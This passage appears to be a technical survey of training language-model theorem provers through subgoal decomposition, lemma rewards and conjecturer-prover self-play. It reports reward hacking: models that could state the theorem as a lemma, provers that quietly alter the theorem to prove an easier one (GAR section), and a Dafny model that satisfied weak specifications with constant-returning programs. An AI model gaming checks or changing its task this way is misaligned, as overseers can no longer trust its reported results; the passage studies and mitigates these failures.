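A failed proof by a language model may contain a few good subgoals in a bad plan. Subgoal decomposition therefore asks for the plan first. According to *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), a survey of the field, the system Draft, Sketch, and Prove turned an informal proof into a formal outline with gaps, and POETRY later broke goals down repeatedly, into subgoals of subgoals. For the inequality above, a good outline is:

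```lean
  have h₁ : a ^ 2 / b ≥ 2 * a - b := by sorry
  have h₂ : b ^ 2 / c ≥ 2 * b - c := by sorry
  have h₃ : c ^ 2 / a ≥ 2 * c - a := by sorry
  linarith
```

Lean accepts this outline, with a warning that the proof uses `sorry`, so the three subgoals together imply the target. Each gap then becomes a problem for the prover. Once the prover has solved all three, a program inserts the proofs into the outline and Lean checks the result.

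Filling the gaps in a proof outline separately can greatly raise the chance of completing the proof. Suppose an outline has four gaps, and the prover has a 10% chance of filling each one in a single attempt. If it writes the whole proof at once, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, so the chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeds is about 1.3%. If it instead makes 32 attempts at each gap, also 128 in total, it fills any one gap with probability 1 − 0.9³² ≈ 0.966, and all four with probability 0.966⁴ ≈ 0.87. This calculation assumes the outline is correct, and finding a correct outline is often the hard part.

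*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) built this into a prover's training. DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, works through the problem in ordinary language and then writes the outline in Lean. A prover with 7 billion parameters tries to fill the gaps, which takes much less compute than using a large model for every attempt.

Each gap gives two training problems. The first is the subgoal with only the original theorem's hypotheses, and the second adds all earlier subgoals as hypotheses. Only the second kind is used to assemble a full proof, but both go into expert iteration. The two versions differ most at the end of an outline. The last step of the outline above takes a single use of `linarith` if `h₁`, `h₂` and `h₃` are hypotheses, but is the same as the original problem if they are not.

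The added hypotheses can also make a bad outline look productive. Suppose the outline had used the three tempting inequalities a²/b ≥ a, b²/c ≥ b and c²/a ≥ c. For positive numbers, these are equivalent to a ≥ b, b ≥ c and c ≥ a, so all three numbers must be equal. With these hypotheses, the last step is true and easy to prove, and the prover gets a reward for proving it. The proof is nearly worthless as practice, even though the statement isn't vacuous (a = b = c = 1 satisfies the hypotheses).

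Ren and colleagues found hundreds of problems that the small prover couldn't solve as a whole, even though it solved every subgoal. They combined each assembled proof with DeepSeek-V3's reasoning about the problem, and used these examples to start training a model with 671 billion parameters. During reinforcement learning, the model's proofs often departed from its own plan. Early in training, an extra reward for proofs that included all the planned subgoals improved accuracy, especially on theorems with long proofs.

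The targets included the validation half of miniF2F. During training, the small prover and DeepSeek-V3 together solved 220 of its 244 problems (90.2%), including ten of the 20 from the International Mathematical Olympiad. On the other half of miniF2F, which was kept out of training, the large model reached a pass@32 of 82.4%. It is unknown how much the subgoals contributed to this result, because the training set also gained many autoformalized problems and no experiment removes only the subgoals.

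*Goedel-Prover* (2025) tried decomposition earlier. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the proofs, a program deleted the parts that proved subgoals, and an existing prover tried to fill them in. Out of 244 problems, this solved only one that the prover couldn't already solve on its own. The prover was weaker than DeepSeek's and didn't train on the subgoals, so it's hard to say which difference mattered most.

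Decomposition can also make use of unsolved synthetic problems. *Spark-Prover-X1* (2025) generated more than 4 million formal statements, but its provers solved only half of them. A language model then wrote proof plans for the unsolved statements, and the resulting subgoals went into the training data.

### Rewarding lemmas when the theorem fails

In DeepSeek's method, a separate model writes the outlines. *Formal Theorem Proving by Rewarding LLMs to Decompose Proofs Hierarchically* (Dong, Mahankali and Ma, 2024) instead trains one model to write both the outlines and the proofs in Isabelle. While writing a proof, the model can state a lemma and carry on as if it were proved. It then tries to prove the lemma separately, perhaps with further lemmas, so a full proof forms a tree.

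If the model proves a lemma but not the theorem, the lemma's proof still earns a reward of 1. The proof of the theorem also enters the training data if it is correct once one grants its lemmas. Its weight is then

γʰ · V(l₁) · V(l₂) · … · V(lₖ),

where h is the proof's length, γ is a number slightly below 1 that favours short proofs, and V(l) is a network's estimate of the chance that the model can prove lemma l. Leaving length aside, a proof that uses two lemmas with estimates of 0.9 and 0.1 gets a weight of 0.09. Proofs that depend on a hopeless lemma therefore count for very little.

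Without filters, the model could easily exploit this scheme by stating the theorem itself as a lemma, which would leave only a one-line proof. Dong and colleagues discard any attempt in which a lemma directly implies the theorem and remove lemmas that the proof doesn't need.

The training theorems came from the Archive of Formal Proofs, the main collection of Isabelle developments, with their human-written lemmas hidden from the model. Lemmas that the model invented and proved made up 37.7% of the stored training examples. The table compares models with and without lemmas, using pass@16 for the two archive test sets and pass@64 for miniF2F.

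| Training | Archive | Archive, newer entries | miniF2F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no lemmas | 43.4% | 39.4% | 40.6% |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 42.4% | 37.7% | 38.9% |
| Fine-tuning, with lemmas | 40.8% | 36.5% | 39.3% |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 45.5% | 39.5% | 39.3% |

On the main archive test, reinforcement learning raised the score by 4.7 points with lemmas and lowered it by 1.0 point without them. The final model beat the best model without lemmas by 2.1 points, or about 90 of the 4,300 theorems. It had no real advantage on the newer entries and did slightly worse on miniF2F, where it failed to propose meaningful lemmas. The comparison is also harder to interpret than the one for hindsight relabelling, because the model with lemmas uses them during the test as well as in training.

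The lemmas were mostly simple. In one good example, the theorem gives the size of a set A after adding an element x, and the model split it into one lemma for x in A and another for x not in A. Other lemmas only reworded something in the training data. In another case, the theorem was that the shortest path from a point to itself has length 0. The model proposed and proved the lemma that no path between two points is shorter than the shortest path between them. Its proof of the theorem contained mistakes, but the lemma still went into the training data.

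### Extracting goals from failed Lean proofs

The worked example at the start of this section follows Lin, Tang and colleagues' *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025). When their prover failed on a problem, they ran `extract_goal` on the attempt and added the unsolved goals to the next round of training. Since an extracted goal may be false, they added its negation too. For each pair, the prover can earn a reward by proving whichever statement is true.

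Bad targets are a serious problem for this method. Human reviewers found that more than 80% of a sample of unsolved problems in Goedel-Pset were incorrectly formalized. If a target is false, any outline that would complete its proof must contain at least one false subgoal. The prover's failures are therefore a much worse source of statements than the dataset as a whole, which makes the negations more useful.

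Lin and colleagues also had a language model, Qwen3-32B, write new problems in ordinary language. The model first tried to solve the original problem. If the prover had failed on that problem, the model wrote simpler problems that each reflected a core step of the solution. If the prover had succeeded, it wrote at least ten new problems meant to be no easier than the original. A translator turned the results into Lean, and a smaller model voted on whether each translation was faithful.

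Some of the changes suggested in the prompt are better than others. A good one replaces the condition a + b + c = 1 with xy + yz + zx = xyz. For positive numbers, this means that 1/x + 1/y + 1/z = 1, so the prover has to find the substitution a = 1/x, b = 1/y, c = 1/z. A weaker one replaces "f(x) is never negative" with "f(x) + (1/x − a)² is never negative". The new claim looks harder but isn't, because it follows from the old one and the fact that a square is never negative.

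Qwen3-32B then judged four times whether each problem was correct and whether it was too simple. The filter dropped a problem as too simple only if all four judgements agreed. The prompt's list of simple problems includes inequalities with an easy sum-of-squares proof, which describes a²/b ≥ 2a − b fairly well. Because the list is fixed, it can't account for the prover's strength. Dropping this subgoal makes sense for a strong prover, but a weak prover stuck on the target inequality would lose the problem it needs.

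The 32-billion-parameter version of Goedel-Prover-V2 reached a pass@32 of 88.1% on miniF2F, compared with 82.4% for the much larger DeepSeek-Prover-V2. The paper's ablations cover other parts of the system, such as self-correction, so they don't show what the extracted goals or the new problems contributed. In a test outside training, Lin and colleagues used `extract_goal` to isolate the gap in a failed proof, solved it separately and put the solution back. The solve rate on miniF2F rose by one or two points for the same compute.

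### Writing problems from error messages

`extract_goal` can only recover what the failed proof states. Leang and colleagues instead gave a language model the theorem, the failed proof and Lean's error message. They asked it to write a simpler problem in ordinary language about the step that had gone wrong, and to include a solution.

They started from 852,641 machine-translated problems and tried to prove each one twice with Goedel-Prover-V2. Lean accepted a proof for 28.1% of the problems. Failed tactics were the most common type of error (30%), followed by references to a property that an object doesn't have (15%) and goals left open (15%). The prompt for generating new problems has an instruction for each type. If a goal is left open, the model turns the goal and its hypotheses into a self-contained problem. If the proof cites a theorem that doesn't exist, the new problem is to prove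 the step that theorem was supposed to justify.

Leang and colleagues selected 258,648 failures with usable error messages. Two models wrote two problems each, and removing near-duplicates left 331,069 problems. This time Lean accepted proofs for 262,247 of them (79.2%), which more than doubled the number of proved statements in this part of the training set.

Many of the new problems are almost certainly very easy. The prompt's example of a good problem is to prove that x + y is positive if x > 5 and y = −2, which `linarith` does at once. One problem in the finished dataset is to prove that 2(a + b) = 78 for positive numbers a and b with b = a + 9 and ab = 360. Such problems may be useful in the first stage of training, where Leang and colleagues put them, but they teach a competent prover very little.

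After fine-tuning on all the proved statements, the two Pythagoras-Prover models scored 79.1% and 84.0% on miniF2F at pass@32. No run left out the problems made from errors, so we can't tell how much those problems helped. Leang and colleagues didn't apply the method to competition problems, partly because they thought the hardest ones can't be simplified faithfully.

### Subgoals in proofs by contradiction

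Filters for vacuous statements cause trouble when the failed proof is a proof by contradiction. One of the theorems in Leang and colleagues' dataset is that 5 is the smallest prime p for which p² + 144 is a perfect square. To rule out p = 2, the proof assumes that 2² + 144 = k², so k² = 148, and derives first k ≤ 12 and then k ≥ 13. As a separate theorem, the claim that k ≤ 12 looks like this:

```lean
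theorem extracted (k : ℕ) (h : k ^ 2 = 148) : k ≤ 12 := by
  nlinarith
```

No natural number squared equals 148, so the theorem is vacuous, and a filter that tries to derive `False` from the hypotheses should discard it. But the prover needs to practise this kind of step.

Every proof by contradiction of a true theorem also produces subgoals with contradictory hypotheses. To prove "if H then C", the proof assumes H and the negation of C, and both remain among the hypotheses of every later subgoal. If the theorem is true, these assumptions contradict each other, so a perfect vacuity filter would discard all such subgoals. It could keep them only if the theorem is false, because then some example satisfies both assumptions.

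Real filters miss many contradictions, which limits the damage. Deriving `False` from H and the negation of C amounts to proving the original theorem, so a prover that can't prove the theorem will usually miss the contradiction too, and the filter will keep the subgoal. The filter does the most harm near the end of a proof, where the contradiction is almost explicit. For example, if the hypotheses include both k ≤ 12 and k ≥ 13, `linarith` finds the contradiction immediately.

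Turning the filter off also causes problems. Because the hypothesis k² = 148 is contradictory, k = 1000 is as provable from it as k ≤ 12, and the negation test can't remove the k = 1000 claim. The prover can also earn its reward by deriving the contradiction and ignoring the conclusion. One remedy is to weaken the hypotheses until they are consistent. The proof of k ≤ 12 only needs k² ≤ 148, and the proof of k ≥ 13 only needs k² ≥ 148. Each weaker hypothesis is true for some values of k, and the prover still practises the same reasoning.

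Hindsight relabelling has this problem in almost every search, because a refutation always starts by assuming the negation of the conjecture. "Bob has no child" is false given the three premises, and the prover derived it only because it had assumed that Alice is nobody's grandparent. False goals did little harm in Aygün and colleagues' system, because the network learns which statements lead to which others, and this doesn't require the goals to be true. They would matter more if one gave the same goals to a language model as theorems to prove.

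### Can easier problems raise the ceiling?

Dong and Ma apply their untested argument, that the difficulty of the training statements limits a prover, to this whole approach. In their view, statements mined from failed proofs are most likely easier than the theorems they come from, so they may speed up training but can't raise the limit. The objection covers the work of Aygün and colleagues and Dong and colleagues' lemma rewards, which Dong and Ma had helped develop a few months earlier.

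Subgoals are usually easier to prove than the theorem they come from. If a theorem has an accepted proof, each subgoal in that proof has a proof that is no longer, and usually much shorter. Leang and colleagues' acceptance rates of 28.1% and 79.2% also support this. The first step of a failed proof may be an exception if it claims something stronger than the theorem, as a²/b ≥ a does, but such claims are often false.

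A subgoal's value for training, though, depends on how its difficulty compares with what the prover can already do. A subgoal of an unsolved theorem can be easier than its parent and still harder than anything the prover has solved. Proving such a subgoal extends what the prover can do and may bring the parent within reach. In the field theory results, for example, a prover that learned only from finished proofs solved 20 of the 278 conjectures, while one that learned from failed searches solved 152. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Proof Generation in Lean 4* similarly reports that proofs built from lemmas allowed reinforcement learning to continue past plateaus.

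This reply works only if the dataset still contains provable theorems that the prover hasn't solved. Dong and Ma's LeanWorkbook run met this condition, since the prover had solved only about half of the provable statements, judging by their audit. But the best provers now solve nearly all of the standard competition benchmarks, so subgoals from competition problems can't teach them much. Open problems would still supply hard subgoals.

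The weaker results suggest that a different limit matters sooner, which is the model's ability to find a plan that works. Dong and colleagues' gains came mostly from theorems whose human-written proofs have at most two levels of lemmas, and the pipeline in *Goedel-Prover* solved only one extra problem. A subgoal helps prove its parent only if it belongs to a working plan, and the models of 2024 and early 2025 rarely found one for the hardest theorems. Simpler versions of an unsolved target don't depend on a plan in this way. They can also come from a conjecturer that has learned to write them when given the target in its prompt.

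## Training the conjecturer and the prover together

In self-play, the conjecturer writes statements, the prover tries to prove them, and the checker decides which proofs are valid. The prover trains on the accepted proofs, as in expert iteration. The conjecturer trains on the statements that gave the prover useful practice, so it can write harder problems as the prover improves.

### Why the reward favours barely provable statements

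Everything depends on what counts as useful practice. Let p be the prover's pass rate on a new statement. If the conjecturer's reward were p, it would do best by writing trivial statements like 0 = 0. If the reward were 1 − p, it would do best with false ones like 1 = 2, which no prover can ever prove. The common solution is to reward difficulty only if the prover succeeds at least once:

reward = 1 − p if p > 0, and 0 if p = 0.

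The highest rewards then go to barely provable statements, on which the prover fails most of the time but not always.

In practice p is an estimate from K sampled proofs, and the choice of K affects how hard the best-rewarded statements are. If each proof succeeds independently with probability p, the average reward is

1 − p − (1 − p)^K.

The last term subtracts the cases in which all K proofs fail, so a very hard statement usually gets no reward, just like a false one. With K = 16, the average reward is 0.14 for a statement with a true pass rate of 1%, peaks at 0.78 for a pass rate of 17%, and falls to 0.50 at 50%. The peak would be at 26% with K = 8 and at 11% with K = 32.

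*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of training to work from 2017 and 2018 in which one model set goals for another in navigation and control tasks. Such training differs from the self-play used to master Go, where two players compete under rules that determine who wins.

Nagashima (2019), in *Designing Game of Theorems*, tried to turn theorem proving into a game of that kind. The obvious version, in which two provers compete to prove theorems from a library, stops showing which prover is better if the target is something like Goldbach's conjecture. Both provers soon master the library but still fail on the target.

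Nagashima therefore proposed taking two slightly altered copies of one prover and having both search for a proof of the target. Each copy collects the subgoals it manages to prove and values them by the importance its own search heuristics assign to them. The copies then try to prove each other's subgoals, and the one that collects more value wins. The game continues with altered copies of the winner until one of them proves the target. This was an early design without experiments. It doesn't train a model to write problems, so it works only if the search for the target happens to produce useful subgoals.

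### Minimo: starting from the axioms

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, a system that learns to pose and prove statements from only a list of axioms. A single language model does both, starting with random weights, so at first it can't write a well-formed statement.

Constrained decoding solves this problem. While the model writes a conjecture, a program works out which continuations could still lead to a valid statement, and the model chooses among those. After "2 + 1 =", for example, it can only write an expression for a number. Fewer than 10% of attempts fail, mostly because they exceed the 150-token limit. Valid statements can still be false, and 2 + 1 = 0 is typical of the early conjectures.

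The system then searches for a proof in Peano, a small proof environment that offers a finite list of possible steps at each point. The model estimates which steps are promising. In the first rounds, the search proves only 10 to 20% of the conjectures. Minimo also takes training examples from failed searches by hindsight relabelling, as Aygün and colleagues' prover does. A search that fails to prove 2 + 1 = 0 may well prove 2 + 1 = 3 along the way, and that result becomes a training example for the conjecturer as well as the prover.

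Minimo measures a statement's difficulty by how unlikely its proof is according to the current model. It labels the least likely 10% of the latest proofs "hard", the next 40% "easy" and the most likely 50% "trivial". Minimo then trains the model to write statements that match a given label, so that it can be asked for hard ones. The labels are relative, so the hardest tenth of a batch is labeled "hard" even if every statement in the batch is easy to prove.

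Poesia and colleagues ran five rounds of 200 conjectures in each of three domains. The table gives the number of steps in the proofs of the system's own conjectures.

| Domain | Average, first round | Average, last round | Longest, first round | Longest, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | 2.75 | 4.21 | 5 | 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 | 3.35 | 4 | 7 |
| Group theory | 2.67 | 5 | 4 | 9 |

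The prover also improved on theorems written by people, which it never trained on. These were 35 theorems from a logic textbook and 10 levels of the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial. Only the final version proved that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1 for all natural numbers, which needs induction on the right variable. When Poesia and colleagues turned off hindsight relabelling, the conjecturer ended up proposing only easy statements in all three domains.

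However, the conjectures became harder mainly by becoming longer. The group-theory conjecture with the longest proof says that if e = (g⁻¹)², then

e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))),

where e is the identity element. Multiplying by e changes nothing, so this only says that e = e. The proof takes nine steps because Minimo never adds its theorems to its library, and every proof has to start again from the axioms. Later work added a reward for conjectures that are useful in other proofs.

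### STP: what the conjecturer gets

Dong and Ma applied the loop to Lean and Isabelle in their Self-play Theorem Prover (STP). It starts from a pretrained language model, so it doesn't need constrained decoding, and it runs for about 50 rounds instead of five.

The model first learns from human-written libraries what a related theorem looks like. Each training example consists of a lemma and two later theorems from the same file that both use the lemma in their proofs. The model is given the lemma and the first theorem with its proof, and learns to write the second theorem.

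During self-play, the conjecturer's input has the same three parts: a seed statement that the prover has already proved, the proof it found, and a lemma used in that proof. Suppose the seed is the earlier inequality 2ab ≤ a² + b², whose proof uses `sq_nonneg`, the lemma that squares are never negative. The conjecturer might then write ab + bc + ca ≤ a² + b² + c². Some inputs contain a placeholder instead of a lemma, so the conjecturer can go in any direction. No lemma may appear in more than a tenth of the inputs, because lemmas like `sq_nonneg` would otherwise dominate.

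The prover then attempts 32 proofs of each conjecture and each unproved statement in the dataset. There are never more conjectures than unproved statements, so at least half of the attempts go to statements from the dataset.

### Four filters on the conjectures

Only some of the conjectures become training examples for the conjecturer.

The first filter keeps conjectures with one to eight successes in 32 attempts, a pass rate above 0 and at most 1/4. This screens out the two basic defects, false and trivial statements. The false statement 2ab < a² + b² would get 0 successes and the trivial 2ab ≤ a² + b² + 17 would probably get all 32, so neither would pass. For true statements, the result depends partly on chance. A conjecture with an underlying pass rate of 10% is kept about 96% of the time, but one with a rate of 0.1% is kept only about 3% of the time. The filter treats all the pass rates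 it accepts alike, whereas a reward of 1 − p favours harder statements even within that range.

The second filter removes irrelevant conjectures by keeping only those with an accepted proof that uses the lemma from the input. Without this filter, the conjecturer could ignore the seed and repeat whichever kind of barely provable statement had worked before.

The third filter is against needless complication. Dong and Ma give each conjecture an elegance score,

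length of its shortest accepted proof / length of the statement,

and drop the fifth of the conjectures with the lowest scores. A long statement with a short proof is suspicious because most of its text is probably decoration. One output printed in the paper assumes that a, b and c are positive with a + b + c = 1, and concludes that

a/a² + b/b² + c/c² ≥ 3/4 and 1/(a + b + c)² + 1/(b + c + a)² + 1/(c + a + b)² ≥ 3/4.

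The first half is the inequality 1/a + 1/b + 1/c ≥ 3/4, although each fraction is already greater than 1. The second half is 3 ≥ 3/4. Length is only a rough measure of elegance, and the cut-off is relative, so if all the conjectures become more complicated, the filter still removes just a fifth of them.

The fourth step answers a lack of variety. In early runs, most conjectures were soon about algebraic manipulation, even when the seeds included number theory. Dong and Ma therefore reweight the remaining conjectures so that, as a group, they resemble the statements still unproved. Let Q give equal weight to each of the m unproved statements, and let P be the weights to be chosen for the conjectures. The aim is to minimize the Wasserstein distance between the two,

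W(P, Q) = min over μ of Σ μ(x, y) d(x, y).

Here μ(x, y) is the amount of weight moved from conjecture x to unproved statement y, and d(x, y) is the cost of moving one unit. The total moved out of each x must equal P(x), and the total moved into each y must equal Q(y). The cost is low when the model represents x and y by similar vectors, which Dong and Ma expect for statements with similar proofs. (It is minus the cosine similarity of the vectors.)

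Because P can be chosen freely, the solution is simple. Each unproved statement gives its weight of 1/m to the nearest conjecture, so

P(x) = (number of unproved statements whose nearest conjecture is x) / m.

Suppose 30% of the unproved statements are about number theory, but only 8 of 100 conjectures are. If the vectors separate topics well, those 8 together get 30% of the weight instead of 8%. But STP stops adding weight to a conjecture once its weight exceeds three times the average, which would limit the 8 to roughly a quarter of the total.

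Many of the unproved statements are false, as Dong and Ma's audit showed, so they are not ideal to imitate. The harm is probably limited, because a false statement can still be about the right topic and the conjectures themselves have to be provable.

The filter for the prover's training data is looser. It keeps accepted proofs from the last three rounds, for conjectures and dataset statements with a pass rate below 1/2. Shorter proofs get more weight. In the Lean run, proofs that Lean checks quickly also get more weight, because checking otherwise took twice as long as writing the proofs.

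### What STP achieved

The Lean run lasted 48 rounds and produced 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs. It proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, compared with 13.2% in the earlier expert-iteration study by Wu and colleagues. The two projects used different models and amounts of compute, so Dong and Ma also ran expert iteration with the same number of proofs per round. STP did better than both versions they tried. In Isabelle, they switched to expert iteration at several checkpoints of a self-play run, and continuing self-play did better each time.

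This is probably because the conjectures give the prover much more to learn from. The prover proved at least 47% of them, compared with at most 0.17% of the unproved dataset statements at the Isabelle checkpoint where expert iteration stalled.

The next table compares pass@128 on two benchmarks. Dong and Ma started with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT and, after self-play, retrained it from scratch on the proofs collected during the run.

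| Training | miniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.4% | 15.9% |
| Starting model plus DeepSeek's reinforcement learning | 51.6% | 18.2% |
| STP, retrained without proofs of conjectures | 58.3% | 17.4% |
| STP, retrained with proofs of conjectures | 61.2% | 19.5% |
| STP on LeanWorkbook alone | 57.2% | 18.0% |

Including the conjectures in this retraining added 2 to 3 percentage points, or about seven problems on miniF2F and four on ProofNet. That gain understates their contribution, because the prover might never have found many of the LeanWorkbook proofs without them.

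The best scores also depended on targets that resemble the tests. The main run included the validation halves of miniF2F and ProofNet. In the second half of the run, the reweighting matched each of these statements to 128 conjectures and each LeanWorkbook statement to one. The run on LeanWorkbook alone reached lower scores, but it was half as long.

### An odd but provable conjecture

Dong and Ma print three conjectures from the last round of the Lean run. One generalizes the sum of a particular geometric series by replacing the constant √5/4 with a variable a. It is a reasonable exercise, although it assumes 0 < a ≤ 1 when the formula holds for every a. Another, generated from the seed theorem 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)², is that (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ for x between 0 and 1 and n ≥ 1. It is harder than the seed but has a similar proof.

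The third is stranger:

```lean
theorem odd_conjecture (x : ℕ) (n : ℕ) (hn : 1 < n) :
    (x ^ n - 1) % (x - 1) ≤ 1
```

The symbol `%` gives the remainder of a division, so the claim is that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1. The seed is the statement that x − 1 divides xⁿ − 1 when x ≥ 2. The remainder is therefore 0, and a person would have written "= 0" instead of "≤ 1". The conjecturer also dropped the condition x ≥ 2, but the statement is still true because Lean's rules for subtraction and division by zero also give a remainder of 0 for x = 0 and x = 1.

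The statement is true, not vacuous, and not a verbatim copy of the seed. Its elegance score was presumably acceptable too, since the statement is short. But it adds only one step to the seed, from divisibility to a remainder of 0. Dong and Ma suggest it may help the model connect algebra with number theory, but they doubt anyone would put it in a dataset. A low pass rate shows only that a statement is difficult for the current prover, perhaps because of its unusual form.

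### GAR: combining two problems into a harder one

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) call the version of self-play in *GAR* adversarial. The conjecturer, Qwen3-8B, combines two ordinary-language problems from a pool of 793,243 into one harder problem. A separate model translates the result into Lean, because Wang and colleagues judged that general models of this size write formal statements poorly. In each round, the prover makes 16 attempts at each of 1,024 statements.

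The conjecturer's reward is

(1 − p)(1 − m) if p > 0, and 0 if p = 0,

where m is the share of the 16 attempts in which the prover altered the statement. The first factor is the usual reward for difficulty, so the conjecturer benefits when the prover fails, as long as it doesn't fail every time. The second factor is there because provers trained to correct their own mistakes sometimes "correct" the theorem too, and then prove an easier one. The prover trains on statements with a pass rate above 0 and up to 1/2, and loses half of the reward for a proof if it altered the statement.

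When Wang and colleagues removed both penalties, the share of statements that the prover altered at least once rose from 43% to 74% over five rounds. With the penalties, it stayed below 40%. But even with them, the share on miniF2F rose during training, from 7% to 13% for one prover and from 24% to 27% for the other. A stricter rule would give no reward for proving a different theorem. Wang and colleagues chose the milder penalty because they feared that the stricter rule would also suppress useful self-correction, but they counted altered statements as failures in their tests.

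The problems did become harder. The original Goedel-Prover-V2 8B wrote correct proofs in 29% of its attempts at a sample of problems from the first round, but only 8% for problems from the fifth. The prover trained with the conjecturer stayed at around 20% from the third round on.

The gains on benchmarks were modest. With 32 attempts per problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B went from solving 172 to 181 of the 244 problems in miniF2F, and from 42 to 48 of the 186 in ProofNet. On PutnamBench, the paper's text reports a gain of four problems, but its table shows a gain of two, from 22 to 24. The next table gives the ablations, which used Goedel-Prover-V2 8B.

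| Training | miniF2F problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 190 |
| Reinforcement learning on existing problems | 189 |
| Combined problems, conjecturer not trained | 190 |
| Harder versions of single problems | 184 |
| Combined problems, conjecturer trained | 196 |

The third and last rows differ only in whether the conjecturer is trained, so comparing them is the most direct test of whether that training helps. But the difference is only six problems, and each row appears to come from a single run of three rounds, so chance could explain much of it.

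### Self-play for verified programs

The same loop works for programs if a program can be checked as strictly as a proof. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses Verus, which checks whether a Rust program meets a formal specification. The conjecturer writes the specification, and the prover writes the program and the proof that it is correct. For example, a specification for finding the largest number in a list requires that the list is non-empty, and that the result is in the list and at least as large as every other entry.

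Their conjecturer is prompted to write a new specification at a given difficulty level. The prompt includes 12 earlier specifications, each labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible according to the prover's latest pass rate, so the labels change as the prover improves. The conjecturer isn't trained on a reward. The following table compares this method with the other systems.

| System | Input to the conjecturer | Statements it aims for | What the prover trains on |
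|---|---|---|---|
| Minimo (Poesia and colleagues) | Axioms and a difficulty label | Hardest 10% of those proved | Proofs, including relabelled ones |
| STP (Dong and Ma) | A proved seed, its proof and a lemma | Pass rate above 0 and up to 1/4, after three more filters | Statements with a pass rate below 1/2 |
| GAR (Wang and colleagues) | Two informal problems | Low pass rate above 0, statement left unaltered | Statements with a pass rate up to 1/2 |
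| PSV (Wilf and colleagues) | 12 labelled specifications | Equal numbers at all four levels | One accepted program per specification |

The prover is a 3-billion-parameter model trained by expert iteration. Wilf and colleagues avoided methods that penalize rejected attempts, because Verus sometimes fails to verify a correct program. They started from a set of 274 specifications called Dafny2Verus and tested the results on two other sets. The table gives pass@1.

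| Training | Dafny2Verus | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 24.1% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Expert iteration without new specifications | 34.5% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Self-play | 65.6% | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| Self-play, training on unchecked programs | 31.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Self-play without difficulty labels | 60.2% | 23.0% | 13.8% |
| Self-play with the same examples in every prompt | 55.0% | 20.3% | 14.3% |

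Self-play scored more than twice as high as expert iteration on MBPP, which was not in the training data. Checking the programs mattered most. On the first two sets, varied examples mattered more than difficulty labels. The labels controlled difficulty only loosely, with an average pass rate of 55% for problems meant to be easy and 36% for problems meant to be hard.

Asking only for hard problems did slightly worse than asking for problems of all difficulty levels, averaging 41.7% instead of 43.3% across all the tests. This is weak evidence against training only on barely provable problems, since many of the problems meant to be hard were not. A 3-billion-parameter model that starts with a pass rate of 24% may also still learn from easier problems.

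The rounds of feedback seem to matter as well. With 1,000 new specifications in total, pass@1 on Dafny2Verus was 21.0% when the conjecturer wrote them all at once and 42.3% when it wrote them over five rounds. Some of this gain may come from extra attempts, because the prover retries the older specifications in every round.

A specification can be as worthless as a trivial theorem. *Propose, Solve, Verify* runs each specification through Verus with a dummy program, and just under half pass. Wilf and colleagues say this check also tests logical consistency, but Verus accepts the specification without checking the dummy program against it. A specification with contradictory input requirements should therefore pass, even though any program would satisfy it.

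*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that learned to write programs in Dafny, another language with built-in verification, from training problems that included weak specifications. When a specification required too little, the model wrote a program that returned a constant, and when a helper function already contained the answer, it wrote one that just called the helper. The verifier correctly accepted these programs, and the model's outputs quickly became short and repetitive.

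### Can the loop keep growing?

*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) gives conditions under which self-play would keep producing new theorems. Chen and Li treat theorems as points in an infinite network and connect two only if every prover under consideration has nearly the same success rate on both. The conjecturer moves at random from a theorem to one of its neighbours. The prover trains on the resulting theorems, and Chen and Li assume that it can then prove most theorems of the kind it trained on.

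The main condition is that there is a constant κ such that, for every finite set of theorems A,

κ · (number of connections leading out of A) ≥ total number of connections of the theorems in A,

where a connection between two members of A counts twice. In other words, at least a share 1/κ of the connections must lead outside, however large A becomes. If A is what the prover can already prove, a fixed share of the conjecturer's moves then reaches something new. Under these assumptions, the number of provable theorems grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

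The condition is demanding, and a network shaped like a square grid fails it. A block of n by n points has 4n² connections by this count, but only 4n lead outside, so the share is 1/n and shrinks as the block grows. In a branching tree where every point has three neighbours, a connected set of n points has 3n connections, and n + 2 of them lead outside, which is always more than a third. Nobody knows whether the theorems that a real prover can reach form a network more like the grid or the tree.

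Exponential growth could also be worthless, since a prover could prove any number of theorems by doing longer and longer sums. Dong and Ma's elegance filter and Minimo's convoluted conjectures suggest that this is a practical problem, and Bailey and colleagues found that conjecturers collapse into artificially complex problems in longer runs. Chen and Li therefore propose counting the theorems a prover can prove and also those within a few steps of them. If two provers can each prove a million theorems, but one can prove only sums, that one has far fewer new theorems within a few steps. Their improved conjecturer chooses among a theorem's neighbours so that its conjectures spread out over the network.

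## Why conjecturers degenerate in long training runs

Most self-play experiments with provers are short, with five rounds for Minimo and about 50 for STP. Bailey and colleagues ran their system for more than 230 rounds, long enough to see a failure that mostly doesn't appear in shorter runs. When they rewarded the conjecturer only for difficulty, it eventually wrote long, contrived statements. The prover could prove many of them, but doing so hardly helped it prove anything else. Their remedy, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), adds a language model that grades each conjecture.

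### Three copies of one model

The goal of SGS is to solve as many as possible of 3,323 fixed target problems from the autoformalized dataset Goedel-Pset. Bailey and colleagues first removed problems that existing provers often solved and problems whose negation a prover could prove. They then drew 5,000 of the rest at random and discarded the 1,677 that GPT-5 mini judged unprovable. The prompt told GPT-5 mini to count a statement with contradictory hypotheses as provable, so some targets may be vacuous. Some targets are probably also false, so the highest possible solve rate is unknown.

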